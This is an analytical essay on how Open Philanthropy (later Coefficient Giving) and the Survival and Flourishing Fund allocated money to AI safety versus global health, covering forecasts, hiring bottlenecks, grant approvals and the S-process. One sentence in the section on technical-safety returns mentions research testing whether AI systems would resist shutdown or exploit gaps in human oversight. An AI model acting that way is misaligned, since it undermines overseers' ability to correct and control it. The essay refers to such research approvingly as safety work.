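The judges, who came from both portfolios, put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Cotra had already put it at 50% by 2040, though for a somewhat easier milestone. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the judges' range corresponds to a yearly chance of 0.5% to 3%, for which the simple rule gives a spending rate of 2.5% to 5%. Open Philanthropy's 4% falls inside that range, so its plan fitted the judges' forecasts better than it fitted Cotra's.

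The contest drew 135 entries but did little to test those forecasts. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winning essays, five of them about the size of the risk. In the sixth, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow used interest rates to assess when transformative AI would arrive. They argued that people who expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon have less reason to save, so lenders should be demanding higher rates. Lenders were not doing so, which meant that either investors were wrong or transformative AI was not close.

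Several readers found this unconvincing. One thought markets obviously weren't expecting AGI, since hardly anyone outside a few small communities had taken the idea seriously until months earlier. Another said the prospect of AI could also make people keener to invest, which would push rates down. A third reader, however, defended the essay, arguing that investors' opinions are at least some evidence because they lose money when they are wrong. One commenter listed overlooked work on the same subject, including Hobbhahn's version of Cotra's model, which had a median of 2036.

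Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI. When asked what had changed, Schukraft said that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton", and that a search for challenges would naturally reward sceptics. The judges didn't publish new probabilities, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the range for 2043 had moved. One commenter on the announcement complained that the choice of winners made Open Philanthropy look less worried just as the problem was becoming urgent.

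### The arguments for a new split

In autumn 2022, Open Philanthropy decided to review how it divided money between portfolios, and it hoped to have an agreed view by the end of 2023. Staff would make a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz. When Berger published the reasoning, all the arguments were about changes since the old split: the organisation had less money, FTX had collapsed, and AI had become prominent. He did not compare the value of a malaria grant with that of an AI grant. The organisation could therefore move money between worldviews without putting them on a common scale, but the arguments showed which way to move money much more clearly than how much to move.

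The argument from falling assets depends on how quickly returns diminish. Berger and Favaloro explained this in 2022 with two imaginary malaria charities. They scored each by how much good a dollar does there, as a multiple of the good it would do if given to someone earning $50,000 a year. A charity that distributes bed nets might score 1,100 on its first $10 million and 1,000 on its next $10 million, because it can expand to a place with slightly less malaria. A charity that researches new treatments might score 2,000 on its first $10 million but only 500 on the next, because few suitable scientists are looking for jobs. If a funder has to raise its bar from 950 to 1,050, the net charity's grant falls from $20 million to $10 million, while the research charity still gets $10 million.

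Berger applied the same reasoning to the two portfolios because he thought that health grants cluster near the bar and catastrophic risk grants don't. The ranking of past grants only partly supports this, since about 45% of longtermist money would have failed the January 2023 bar, so that portfolio was sensitive to a higher bar too. The yearly allocation to GiveWell's charities fell further, by 71%, but without a common unit it is impossible to tell whether the two bars had risen by similar amounts.

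Falling assets also can't explain all of the cut to global health. In July 2022, when assets were down by about 40%, Open Philanthropy set its global health bar at 1,100 to 1,200. By October 2023 assets had recovered to a third below their peak, yet the bar had risen to just over 2,000, according to *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023). Berger and Oehlsen gave two further reasons for the increase: Open Philanthropy now planned to spend less on global health than staff had expected, and newer programmes, such as those on air pollution and drug development, had found better uses for the money. Part of the increase in the bar was therefore a result of moving money between portfolios, not a reason for moving it.

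FTX's collapse had a more direct effect on the split. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. When the fund closed, Berger and his colleagues cut their estimate of all future philanthropy for reducing these risks by more than half. Where they lack clear data, they assume logarithmic returns, so halving the money in a field doubles the good done by the next dollar.

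In an invented example, a funder has $100 million a year and considers the two portfolios equally valuable. It expects FTX, the only other donor, to give $40 million to catastrophic risks. Under logarithmic returns, each portfolio should receive $70 million in total, so the funder gives only $30 million to catastrophic risks.

| Situation | FTX's money for catastrophic risks | Funder's money for catastrophic risks | Funder's money for global health |
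|---|---|---|---|
| FTX is giving | $40M | $30M | $70M |
| FTX has collapsed | none | $50M | $50M |
| FTX has collapsed and the funder's budget is a quarter smaller | none | $37.5M | $37.5M |

Together, the two shocks raise the funder's spending on catastrophic risks by a quarter and cut its spending on global health almost by half, without any change in views about AI. While FTX was still giving, a new forecast would have had to make catastrophic risk work 80% more valuable relative to global health to raise its share of the funder's spending from 30% to 50%.

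Berger attributes Open Philanthropy's actual 70/30 split to a shortage of good longtermist grants, so it didn't arise this way. In November 2022, a reader suggested that the organisation should now move money from health to longtermist causes. Another reader asked whether it had moved money the other way when FTX appeared, and a third checked the public grants and saw no sign that it had. The expected FTX money seems to have influenced plans for future years more than grants already made.

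The size of this effect depends on timelines, which Berger didn't mention here. FTX would have given most of the tens of billions over many years, and a funder who expects transformative AI within ten years should count only the money that would have arrived by then. If the Future Fund supplied 40% of longtermist grants in 2022, its closure left 60% of current funding and made the next dollar about 1.7 times as valuable, rather than more than twice as valuable. A short timeline therefore weakens the argument somewhat, although the fund had planned to grow.

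As public interest in AI grew, journalists and politicians no longer neglected its risks, but Berger still saw little money from other philanthropists. The problem looked more tractable, because governments were drafting laws, holding summits and setting up AI safety institutes, and were willing to consider ideas they would once have dismissed. Some of Berger's colleagues were less surprised by the recent AI breakthroughs because they had already thought such advances very likely. Berger had not, and he now expected AI to have more transformative effects, which made avoiding bad outcomes more important.

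This personal update is the only part of the argument for the new split that cites a changed expectation about AI, and in it Berger wrote about how much AI would transform, not how soon. Elsewhere he expected AI to have vast effects "over the next few decades". The change in 2024 was that Berger, the chief executive, had accepted part of what the AI staff already believed.

### The cut to GiveWell

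Most of the reduction in global health funding fell on GiveWell's recommended charities. Open Philanthropy had allocated $350 million to them in 2022, and in October 2023 it committed $300 million for the next three years. That returned the allocation to its 2020 level of $100 million a year, which was also close to an older plan. According to Coefficient Giving, the organisation had once expected to give roughly 10% of its eventual total to GiveWell's recommendations.

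Besides the quick effect of a higher funding bar on bed nets, Berger and Oehlsen pointed to GiveWell's success in raising money from other donors. GiveWell's median projection for 2024 was $421 million from those donors, up from about $117 million five years earlier. Because they would fund GiveWell's best opportunities anyway, Open Philanthropy's money would go to weaker ones. GiveWell's share was also easier to cut than the rest, because about three quarters of the 2024 spending planned for Open Philanthropy's own health programmes came from budgets it had already promised to programme officers.

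GiveWell (2023) wrote that the reduced sum was roughly what it had expected that April, though less than it had expected a couple of years earlier. It had been spending the 2022 money slowly as a precaution. If charities prevent a death for about $5,000, as GiveWell estimates for its top charities, a reduction of $250 million a year would lead to about 50,000 more deaths a year, unless other donors fill the gap or Open Philanthropy's new uses for the money save as many lives.

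Little of the money Open Philanthropy saved by reducing GiveWell's allocation can have gone directly to AI. Its AI and biosecurity grants totalled $198 million in 2024, less than the yearly reduction, and most of those grants would have been made without the cut. In the short run, the cut mainly protected other health programmes and left more capital to spend later.

Berger planned to let programmes within the health portfolio bid for extra money each year, so that the last dollar spent in each would do about as much good. He announced no such process between the two portfolios, and expected to revisit their split before the end of 2026. Forecasts could change a great deal before then, as they had between the start of the review and its publication. The AI programme would have to respond to any changes mostly with money already set aside for catastrophic risks.

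### Whether doubling was too cautious

Cirstea called the plan to double catastrophic risk spending potentially "wildly conservative". He guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI in the previous year, so doubling would bring it to at most $300 million, or about 1.5% of the more than $20 billion the organisation could in principle spend in total. Many of the people who had thought hardest about AI had median timelines under ten years, and a fair number had medians under five. He also doubted that good uses for the money were so scarce, and suggested training more researchers, paying people to work independently, and using AI to automate safety research.

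Comparing AI spending with the whole $20 billion exaggerates the problem, because that money also had to pay for global health. If longtermist work received 30–50% of it, $300 million would be 3–5% of that share, still far below the 13% a year needed to spend the share in ten years.

The plan looks cautious even without assuming a short AI timeline. Berger estimated that the supply of grants above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. At that rate it would double in less than two years, while Open Philanthropy aimed to double its spending over "the next few years". However, he had early evidence that the growth was slowing. If it stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it hadn't decided which.

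In reply to Cirstea, Open Philanthropy said that a shortage of staff was the main limit on AI safety spending. Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants there, agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held the work back. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. A funder short of both staff and excellent projects can't use a larger budget well, whatever its AI timeline forecast.

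This defence has a weakness, because the number of good opportunities depends on the bar for funding, and the bar depended on how long the money had to last. A funder that plans to spend its capital in ten years can set a lower bar than one that plans for 20 or 50, so more projects will clear it. Karnofsky had replied in 2023 that the extra projects weren't good enough, but he was judging a list of past grants, which included nothing from people who never applied or organisations that didn't yet exist.

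Open Philanthropy later accepted part of the criticism. It wrote that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was now "playing catch-up". The doubling target was soon out of date, since the $1 billion expected for AI in 2026 is more than three times the level Cirstea had considered too low.

A later forum post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, makes the harsher charge that Open Philanthropy had bad AI timelines and let them control its funding. The record of the review supports this only indirectly. Forecasts barely appear in the arguments for the new split, but a horizon of decades helped set the bar that AI grants had to meet.

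### The delay to work on lead poisoning

The review also delayed other work, including work on lead exposure. About half of all children in low- and middle-income countries have more lead in their blood than the level at which the World Health Organization recommends action. Open Philanthropy had considered the problem since 2019, and in 2021 it received a report it had commissioned. Berger writes that it then took two and a half years to start working on lead in earnest, and made only three grants in the meantime.

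The review caused only part of the delay to the lead programme. At first, staff left lead to GiveWell, which was already making grants in that area. In July 2022 the person who ran GiveWell's lead work moved to Open Philanthropy, and colleagues then spent nine months on further studies, which repeatedly confirmed that the problem deserved money. By March 2023 they were ready to advertise for someone to run a programme, but they waited because nobody knew how much money global health would have after the review. Lead got its own budget six months later.

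The review was meant to decide how much funding to move towards catastrophic risks. Its clearest harm was a six-month halt to a health programme that staff already believed in. AI grants didn't face the same freeze, because the pause had ended before the review got far. Berger thought each decision to wait had seemed reasonable at the time, but he concluded that staff should have funded the best opportunities they had already found, even if they might have had to cut back later.

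## Why budgets turned into grants slowly

In March 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it hoped to double its catastrophic risk spending within a few years. A larger budget only allows staff to spend more. Someone still has to take charge of a field, find people with good projects or persuade people to start them, investigate each proposal, and get a senior colleague to approve it. All of these steps were slow in AI safety, and the delays were worst in technical safety, which is research on how to make AI systems themselves safe.

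### The technical team that emptied

Catastrophic risk grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the number of programme staff only doubled, so each person handled more than three times as much money. Berger concluded that the organisation had hired too slowly to take up all the opportunities that appeared as concern about AI grew. Three of its four most senior leaders in this area had been there for at least eight years, which suggested to him that it had given newer people too few chances to lead. He added that other funders had neglected these risks, so there were few experienced professionals to hire.

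By about 2020, Nick Beckstead ran a team of three full-time grantmakers for technical safety, with a fourth person working half time. All three full-time grantmakers left for other jobs in 2021. Cotra's *New roles on my team* (2023) describes what happened next.

| Period | Who handled technical grants | Technical grants |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 to 2021 | Beckstead's team of three, plus one person half time | well under $25M a year |
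| 2021 to autumn 2022 | Karnofsky for large grants, one colleague for small ones | about $25M in 2022 |
| Autumn 2022 to late 2024 | Cotra, with a first hire in autumn 2023 | about $25M in 2023 by October, $46M in 2024 |
| 2025 | A new team under Favaloro | $157M |

Cotra took over just before FTX collapsed and spent the first months almost entirely on emergency grants to organisations that had lost FTX money. The collapse therefore removed a funder and also used up scarce staff time.

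Technical giving was higher in 2022 than in the previous several years, although fewer people were working on it. A few people can give a lot of money through large grants to established groups, such as the Redwood Research grant that Karnofsky handled personally, but they have less time to look for new ones. Cotra thought that with more staff the total could "pretty readily double or more".

The governance team, which funds work on laws, company policies and international agreements, hired slowly because its priorities kept changing, according to its leader, Luke Muehlhauser. He said in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, that he hadn't wanted to recruit people for jobs that might soon disappear. He came to see this as a mistake and wished he had started hiring by 2021. In October 2023, after three recent hires, the team was still constantly turning down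 opportunities for lack of time.

### Why recruitment was difficult

Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 catastrophic risk jobs in autumn 2023. About three weeks later, 53 people had applied for the technical roles and roughly twice as many for the governance ones, though many applicants wait until the deadline. Hiring often took two to three months because the organisation wanted evidence from several work tests and interviews.

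The team also set a high bar for hiring. Eli Rose, who made grants for recruitment and training, said that in past rounds the team would often have hired nobody if the best one to three candidates had been unavailable. Some rounds ended without a hire. Rose tentatively guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high, although a team that is unsure of its strategy has reason to want people with a wide range of skills.

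Pay made it harder for Open Philanthropy to fill technical roles, because the people it wanted could earn more at AI companies and sometimes at other non-profits. It set salaries by comparison with other large foundations, and didn't want pay to be the main reason people joined or left. It raised the advertised technical salaries moderately in 2023. By 2026 some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at a company, doing safety work that they considered about as useful as grantmaking.

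*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's staff, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. An extra $300,000 in salary would add only 1% to the cost of those grants, so if the estimate is even roughly right, keeping pay modest saved little compared with the grants that vacancies held up.

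In 2024 Cotra moved to tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outsider with long experience in technical safety to take over the grants, but the search failed. Favaloro, who already worked there, took the job late that year.

### Finding projects and approving them

New grantees can take years to grow enough to use large grants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, according to Coefficient Giving. A funder that wanted to spend tens of millions of dollars on such programmes in 2023 would have needed to start several of them years earlier.

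Grantmakers also affect how many proposals exist. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* points out that they "don't just evaluate proposals" but also prompt researchers to write them. Some projects don't even have a founder. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of the governance team advertised for recruiters to find people to start them. Founder searches at first take a lot of staff time per dollar granted, but the resulting organisation may absorb far more money later.

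A member of the governance team wrote in 2025 that the senior staff who approved grants had too little time, which delayed decisions on proposals. Junior grantmakers responded by investigating longer, so that their managers wouldn't need to ask for more information.

Hiring junior staff doesn't solve this if a manager still has to review every grant. Suppose a grantmaker needs a week to investigate a grant, and a manager needs half a day to review it. A manager who can spare one day a week can review two grants, which is the output of two grantmakers. A third grantmaker would only make the queue longer, unless the manager delegated some approvals or spent less time on each.

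Rosenfeld and maura (2025) reported in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* that two team leaders regretted not hiring a chief of staff sooner to take work off them, and called the delay a serious mistake. By then, a shortage of leadership time was increasingly limiting the whole catastrophic risks portfolio.

### "Too slow"

Outsiders had noticed the low technical spending before Berger acknowledged it. In autumn 2024, one of them searched the public grants database and counted $28 million in technical grants that year, less than in 2022. About 68% of the money paid for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. The outsider found that spending on other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022, and complained that very few grants aimed directly at making AI systems safe.

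A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the figure wasn't comparable with earlier years because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet online. Evaluations made up so much of the total because the organisation had asked for proposals on them. The staff member also argued that evaluations are valuable because evidence that a model is dangerous can persuade people to accept safeguards that require money and effort.

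The year's final figures partly support each side. Technical grants totaled $46 million, with about $25 million going to benchmarks for AI agents and roughly $21 million to other technical work. The $21 million is more than twice the $9 million implied by the outsider's count. But Cotra had put all technical grants at about $25 million in 2022, so there is little sign that funding for technical work other than benchmarks had grown in two years.

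In March 2025 Berger wrote that the rate of technical spending in 2024 had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy should have expanded earlier. He said it hadn't made this a higher priority mainly because it found qualified senior people hard to hire and was disappointed with the results of past technical grants. He thought the organisation hadn't adjusted its views quickly enough as progress in AI changed what technical research could achieve.

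This mistake is different from expecting transformative AI too late, because the return on a grant depends on how much researchers can learn with the money as well as how long they have. Before capable language models existed, researchers had to study many of the predicted dangers through theory or much simpler systems. With better models, they could test whether an AI would resist shutdown or exploit gaps in human oversight, and then try countermeasures.

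The effects of the two beliefs on a project's value multiply. In the earlier rough calculation, moving the median forecast from 30 years away to 10 doubled the chance that a two-year project would matter. If better models also let researchers learn three times as much per dollar, the project becomes six times as valuable. A funder that accepted the shorter timeline but kept its old view of research would count only the doubling, and would value the project at a third of its worth.

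Cotra seems to have made both updates well before the organisation acted on them. In October 2023, 17 months before Berger's admission, Cotra already expected well over half the value of that year's technical projects to come from evidence of dangerous capabilities and of misalignment emerging in models, and wrote that technical giving was far below where it should be. Having someone with short timelines and a favourable view of the new research responsible for the grants was therefore not enough to make spending rise quickly.

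### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy requested proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could ask for anything from credits to run experiments on commercial AI models to the starting budget of a new organisation. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with much more available if the applications were good. It described the request as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

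The organisation also simplified its approval process for this request. Its technical giving tripled in 2025. That total includes grants made outside the request, so it doesn't measure the response directly, but it suggests that many researchers could use money once a funder asked for proposals and had time to review them.

Open Philanthropy treated preparing for short timelines as a separate project. Early in 2025 it set a goal of responding faster if transformative AI turned out to be close, and Claire Zabel started a team to work out what to do if the technology arrived within a few years. By November the team was hiring a chief of staff to help launch projects that would be especially valuable in that case. Open Philanthropy's other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across a range of possible arrival dates.

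This arrangement suits an organisation whose staff disagree about timelines. Zabel's team can fund an urgent project that would be a poor choice if AI were 20 years away, without first persuading the rest of the organisation that AI will arrive sooner. The arrangement is also a more direct response to shorter forecasts than the growth in technical grants, because the organisation would have had reason to increase those grants on any timeline once the research became more productive. The arrangement began about three years after Cotra's 2022 update.

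In 2026 Coefficient Giving extended the simpler approvals. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides its main investigator, and investigations are shorter, especially for grants clearly above the bar. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The grant is for setting up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The governance grantmaker who had described the slow approvals in 2025 added in May 2026 that the description no longer seemed accurate.

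Larger grants saved even more staff time per dollar. Resolution announced its $160 million grant in July 2026, the month after it was set up, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant was slightly bigger than all of the previous year's technical giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

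Only $108 million of the grant is firm. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, so Resolution has taken over from the funder part of the work of turning money into research. The firm part includes a small budget for Resolution to fund other researchers, so it also takes on some of the grantmaking.

When Open Philanthropy blamed its low AI spending on a lack of staff in 2024, a reader suggested giving away more money per hour of staff time. The Resolution grant shows that this can work, but only if a team can use that much money. Speed also raises the risk of funding weak projects, as many funders did when money seemed plentiful because of FTX.

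These changes didn't end the shortage of staff. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) was recruiting more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists to help allocate around $1 billion that year, and called itself "acutely capacity-constrained". It had also created a full-time job, held by Webster, to help staff work faster with AI tools (Webster 2026, *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*). Replying to an earlier version of the 2026 recruitment post, Scott Alexander had asked why charities didn't simply hire some of the many bright young people who want such work. Rose's account of earlier hiring rounds suggests one reason, which is that the organisation thought very few of its many applicants could do the job.

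### What the donors would fund

Some grants needed the donor's approval as well as the grantmaker's. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that it had made this decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. Its leaders had taken on too much during its rapid expansion, and it wanted to concentrate on work that they believed in and had time to engage with. In a discussion of the decision, Moskovitz wrote that energy, attention and political influence were more limited than capital.

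Work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals was among the areas that lost money. According to a contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on these animals. The contributor also suspected that the decision had cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for research on whether digital minds could be sentient. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore that subject, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it. By October 2025 Good Ventures had become open to funding research on digital minds, and to considering more right-of-centre work on AI policy case by case.

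These limits mattered most in AI policy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of conservative policy groups that might do useful work but not suit Good Ventures. Many grantees also don't want a single donor to supply most of their budget. If a group wants at least half of its money from other donors, and those donors give $1 million, it can accept at most $1 million from Good Ventures.

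Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically offer other donors AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding. The estimate appeared in an appeal to those donors, so it warrants some caution. If it is right, excellent AI projects were short of money while a willing funder had plenty, and a larger AI budget at Good Ventures wouldn't have solved that. But Good Ventures planned to increase its giving in its existing fields, so its restrictions explain little of the slow growth in technical safety grants.

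### Weighing the explanations

A fixed worldview share does not seem to explain the delay, because it would have left staff with strong AI grants ready and no budget for them. The pause and the higher bar after FTX's collapse may have had that effect for a time, but by 2025 the technical team was offering to spend well beyond its planned $40 million. The review of the split between causes held up the programme on lead poisoning in March 2023, but it didn't stop AI recruitment. Cotra had started recruiting privately for the technical team early that year.

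A fixed share also can't explain why teams in the same portfolio grew so differently. The team that funds recruitment and community-building went from one person in early 2019 to four in 2021, and its yearly commitments rose from about $17 million to $60 million, according to Open Philanthropy (2022). Over the same period, the technical team fell apart. The long-run spending plan could still have slowed grantmaking indirectly, since leaders who expect to spend slowly over decades have less reason to hire quickly.

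The shortage of staff fits these differences much better. For example, Open Philanthropy recognised early that protecting AI companies' models from theft was important, but for years no one was clearly in charge of that work, so it made too few grants. Berger thought the organisation had probably been too slow to hire someone for it.

Open Philanthropy had only one or two technical safety grantmakers even as it recruited dozens of people overall. It nearly doubled its staff in 2022 and added more than 30 people in 2023, according to Open Philanthropy (2023), then grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 in 2024. Technical specialists were harder to find, but disappointment with past grants had also made hiring them less of a priority. Much of the evidence for a staff shortage also comes from job advertisements and recruitment posts, in which the organisation had an obvious reason to stress how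 badly it needed applicants.

The evidence for a shortage of good proposals is mixed. Favaloro searched in 2024 and found few excellent projects, yet a year later the organisation made more than 200 technical grants. Better models and growing interest in safety had probably created many projects that didn't exist in 2023, so the later grants don't prove that the earlier search was careless. The supply of proposals also depends on staffing, since a grantmaker with time to spare can help researchers develop them.

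Mistaken beliefs about returns probably did the most to prolong the delay in technical safety, because they weakened the case for rebuilding the team after 2021. They didn't cause the original departures, and they don't explain the delay in governance, where uncertainty about strategy held back hiring. This explanation relies heavily on Berger's own account, written after technical research had begun to look more successful.

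Open Philanthropy's internal records could test whether a lack of staff or doubts about returns slowed its spending. Its staff predict the main outcomes of the grants they approve and track those predictions. If their expectations for technical grants rose in 2023 but spending did not, a lack of staff is the better explanation. If expectations rose only in late 2024, doubts about returns were the main problem. A list of rejected and abandoned proposals, with reasons, would show how often good projects went unfunded because the budget had run out and how often because nobody had time to investigate them.

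The quality of new staff's grants would help show whether the organisation lacked grantmakers or good projects. If each new hire finds projects as good as those colleagues were already funding, it had too few grantmakers, but if quality falls steadily as the team grows, good projects were scarce. According to the May 2026 recruitment post, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent, but that alone doesn't show how much good the extra grants would have done.

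## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: allocation without worldview budgets

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no global health budget, so its record gives some idea of how a funder without one responds to shorter timelines. It also avoids much of the hiring that slowed Open Philanthropy, because it recruits evaluators for one grant round at a time.

### How the S-process divides money

The S-process (the S stands for "simulation") lets people who disagree divide a donor's money without first agreeing on what is best. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a recent version. In outline, it works like this:

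1. For each applicant, each recommender states how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding. The value can fall as the applicant gets more money, but it can't rise.
2. The funder does the same for the recommenders, stating how much good it would do to let each of them direct another dollar.
3. An algorithm spends a simulated budget a little at a time. Each dollar goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, who passes it to the applicant that looks best given what everyone has received so far.
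4. The recommenders look at the result, discuss where they disagree and revise their values, and the algorithm runs again.
5. After several meetings, the funder makes final adjustments and decides what to pay.

Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $600,000 to divide between three applicants. One tests AI models for dangerous abilities, one runs a doctoral programme in AI safety, and one plans how to feed people after a nuclear war. The table shows how much good per dollar each recommender expects from each successive $100,000.

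| Recommender | Applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | AI testing | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Anna | AI doctorates | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Anna | Food | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | AI testing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | AI doctorates | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Food | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The funder trusts them equally, so they take turns directing $100,000. On their first two turns, Anna chooses the testing group and Ben chooses the food group. Anna values a third payment to the testing group at 5 and a first payment to the doctoral programme at 7, so she chooses the programme. Ben values a third payment to the food group at 4 and a second payment to the doctoral programme at 3, so he chooses food again, which leaves AI with half the money.

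Now suppose Anna's timeline shortens. If she doubles her values for both AI applicants, nothing changes, because she was already giving everything to AI and the algorithm never compares her numbers with Ben's. But she might instead double the value of testing and halve the value of doctorates, which take years to produce results. Her third payment then goes to the testing group, leaving the doctoral programme without any money. Ben values the programme's first $100,000 at 5, so he funds it instead of giving the food group a third payment, even though his own values haven't changed. AI's share rises to two thirds.

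| Change from the starting case | AI testing | AI doctorates | Food | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 50% |
| Anna doubles her values for all AI work | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 50% |
| Anna doubles testing and halves doctorates | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 67% |
| The funder lets Anna direct two thirds of the money | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 67% |
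| The round grows to $800,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | 63% |

A funder with a shorter timeline can therefore raise AI's share by giving more weight to recommenders like Anna, or by choosing more of them. A larger round can also change the share without any change in beliefs, because recommenders run out of good options in their favourite field and turn to other fields. The share also depends on what applicants work on. If the food group switched to AI and Ben valued its new work just as highly, AI's share would rise from half to 100%.

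Each recommender's pot of money resembles a worldview budget because Anna and Ben don't need a common unit. It differs in that Anna may spend hers on food and Ben his on AI, and the funder can choose new recommenders and weights for every round.

### The recommenders' influence

The process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over applicants that everybody quite likes. In 2025 the company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation for $667,000 although at least two recommenders wanted to disown it publicly. Because one recommender can get a project funded without persuading the others, the process suits those with short timelines who favour urgent AI projects, but it equally suits those who are excited about longevity.

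Since 2024, the fund has divided its recommenders into a Main Track of six people and Fairness and Freedom Tracks of three people each (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025 applicants could flag their work as relevant to fairness, freedom or both, but recommenders in any track could support them. The fund also added a "synthetic mean recommender", which acts on the average of everyone's values and so gives some money to applicants with broad support.

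The fund had expected Freedom Track recommenders to direct $2–4 million in 2025. They directed $14 million, nearly as much as the Main Track's $15 million, although the Main Track had twice as many recommenders. The Fairness Track directed only $1.8 million. Freedom and Main Track recommenders also favored very different organizations. PIBBSS, which supports AI safety research, got $1 million from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people making dangerous pathogens, got $1.4 million from the Main Track and $77,000 from the Freedom Track.

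Some of the people Tallinn chose had well-known views on AI. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was a Main Track recommender in 2024. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, took part in 2025. Their involvement meant that the allocation could move towards AI without Tallinn setting a target for it. It doesn't prove that he was looking for people who expected short timelines, since most people who know this field well have strong opinions about AI.

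### Totals and AI's share

The yearly totals in the table come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except the 2025 total, which comes from that year's recommendations. The shares come from adding up the individual grants on the fund's list.

| Year | Total in S-process rounds | AI's share, strict count | AI's share, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4M | 37% | 59% |
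| 2021 | $19.4M | 27% | 60% |
| 2022 | $18.1M | 39% | 47% |
| 2023 | $42.3M | 55% | 68% |
| 2024 | $24.0M | 68% | 70% |
| 2025 | $34.3M | 66% | 71% |

The strict count includes only grantees that work mainly on AI, such as research groups, AI policy institutes and training programmes for safety researchers. The broad count adds five organisations with a wider remit for which AI was still a large part of their work: Lightcone Infrastructure (which runs the forum LessWrong), the Center for Applied Rationality, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Both counts leave out general policy groups such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on AI and pandemics. Some of these classifications are debatable, and changing them could move any year's figure by a few percentage points.

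The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which the grant list doesn't seem to itemise, so the shares for that year cover only the rest. The 2024 total includes a special round of $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are devices built into AI chips that could enforce rules on how people use the chips. Without that round, the strict share for 2024 would be 61%.

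The 2024 total also leaves out about $16.6 million from a new Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. That includes $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. About two thirds of the committee's money went to AI, a similar share to the S-process rounds.

### Checking the 2025 figures

The grants in the 2025 announcement add up to the fund's stated total of $34.3 million. The fund expected to pay out $34.9 million because some applicants had already received "speculation grants" larger than their final recommendations. However, about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million was in matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, could claim 25 cents for every outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000.

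*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an EA Forum post, puts AI's share much higher than the table does. It assigns each of 89 grantees to one or two causes based on their websites. Grantees clearly focused on AI received $28.2 million, or $30.6 million including those with some AI work. The average of the two, $29.4 million, is about 86% of the round. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and the rest went to fertility, longevity, forecasting and other causes.

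Even the lower of those sums is $5.4 million more than the strict count. Reaching it requires including organisations such as Lightcone and policy groups whose work was once more general. The author chose to judge grantees by their work over the previous two years, having seen many of them switch mainly or entirely to AI. This works for describing a single year, but comparing 86% with a strict count for 2020 would greatly exaggerate the change.

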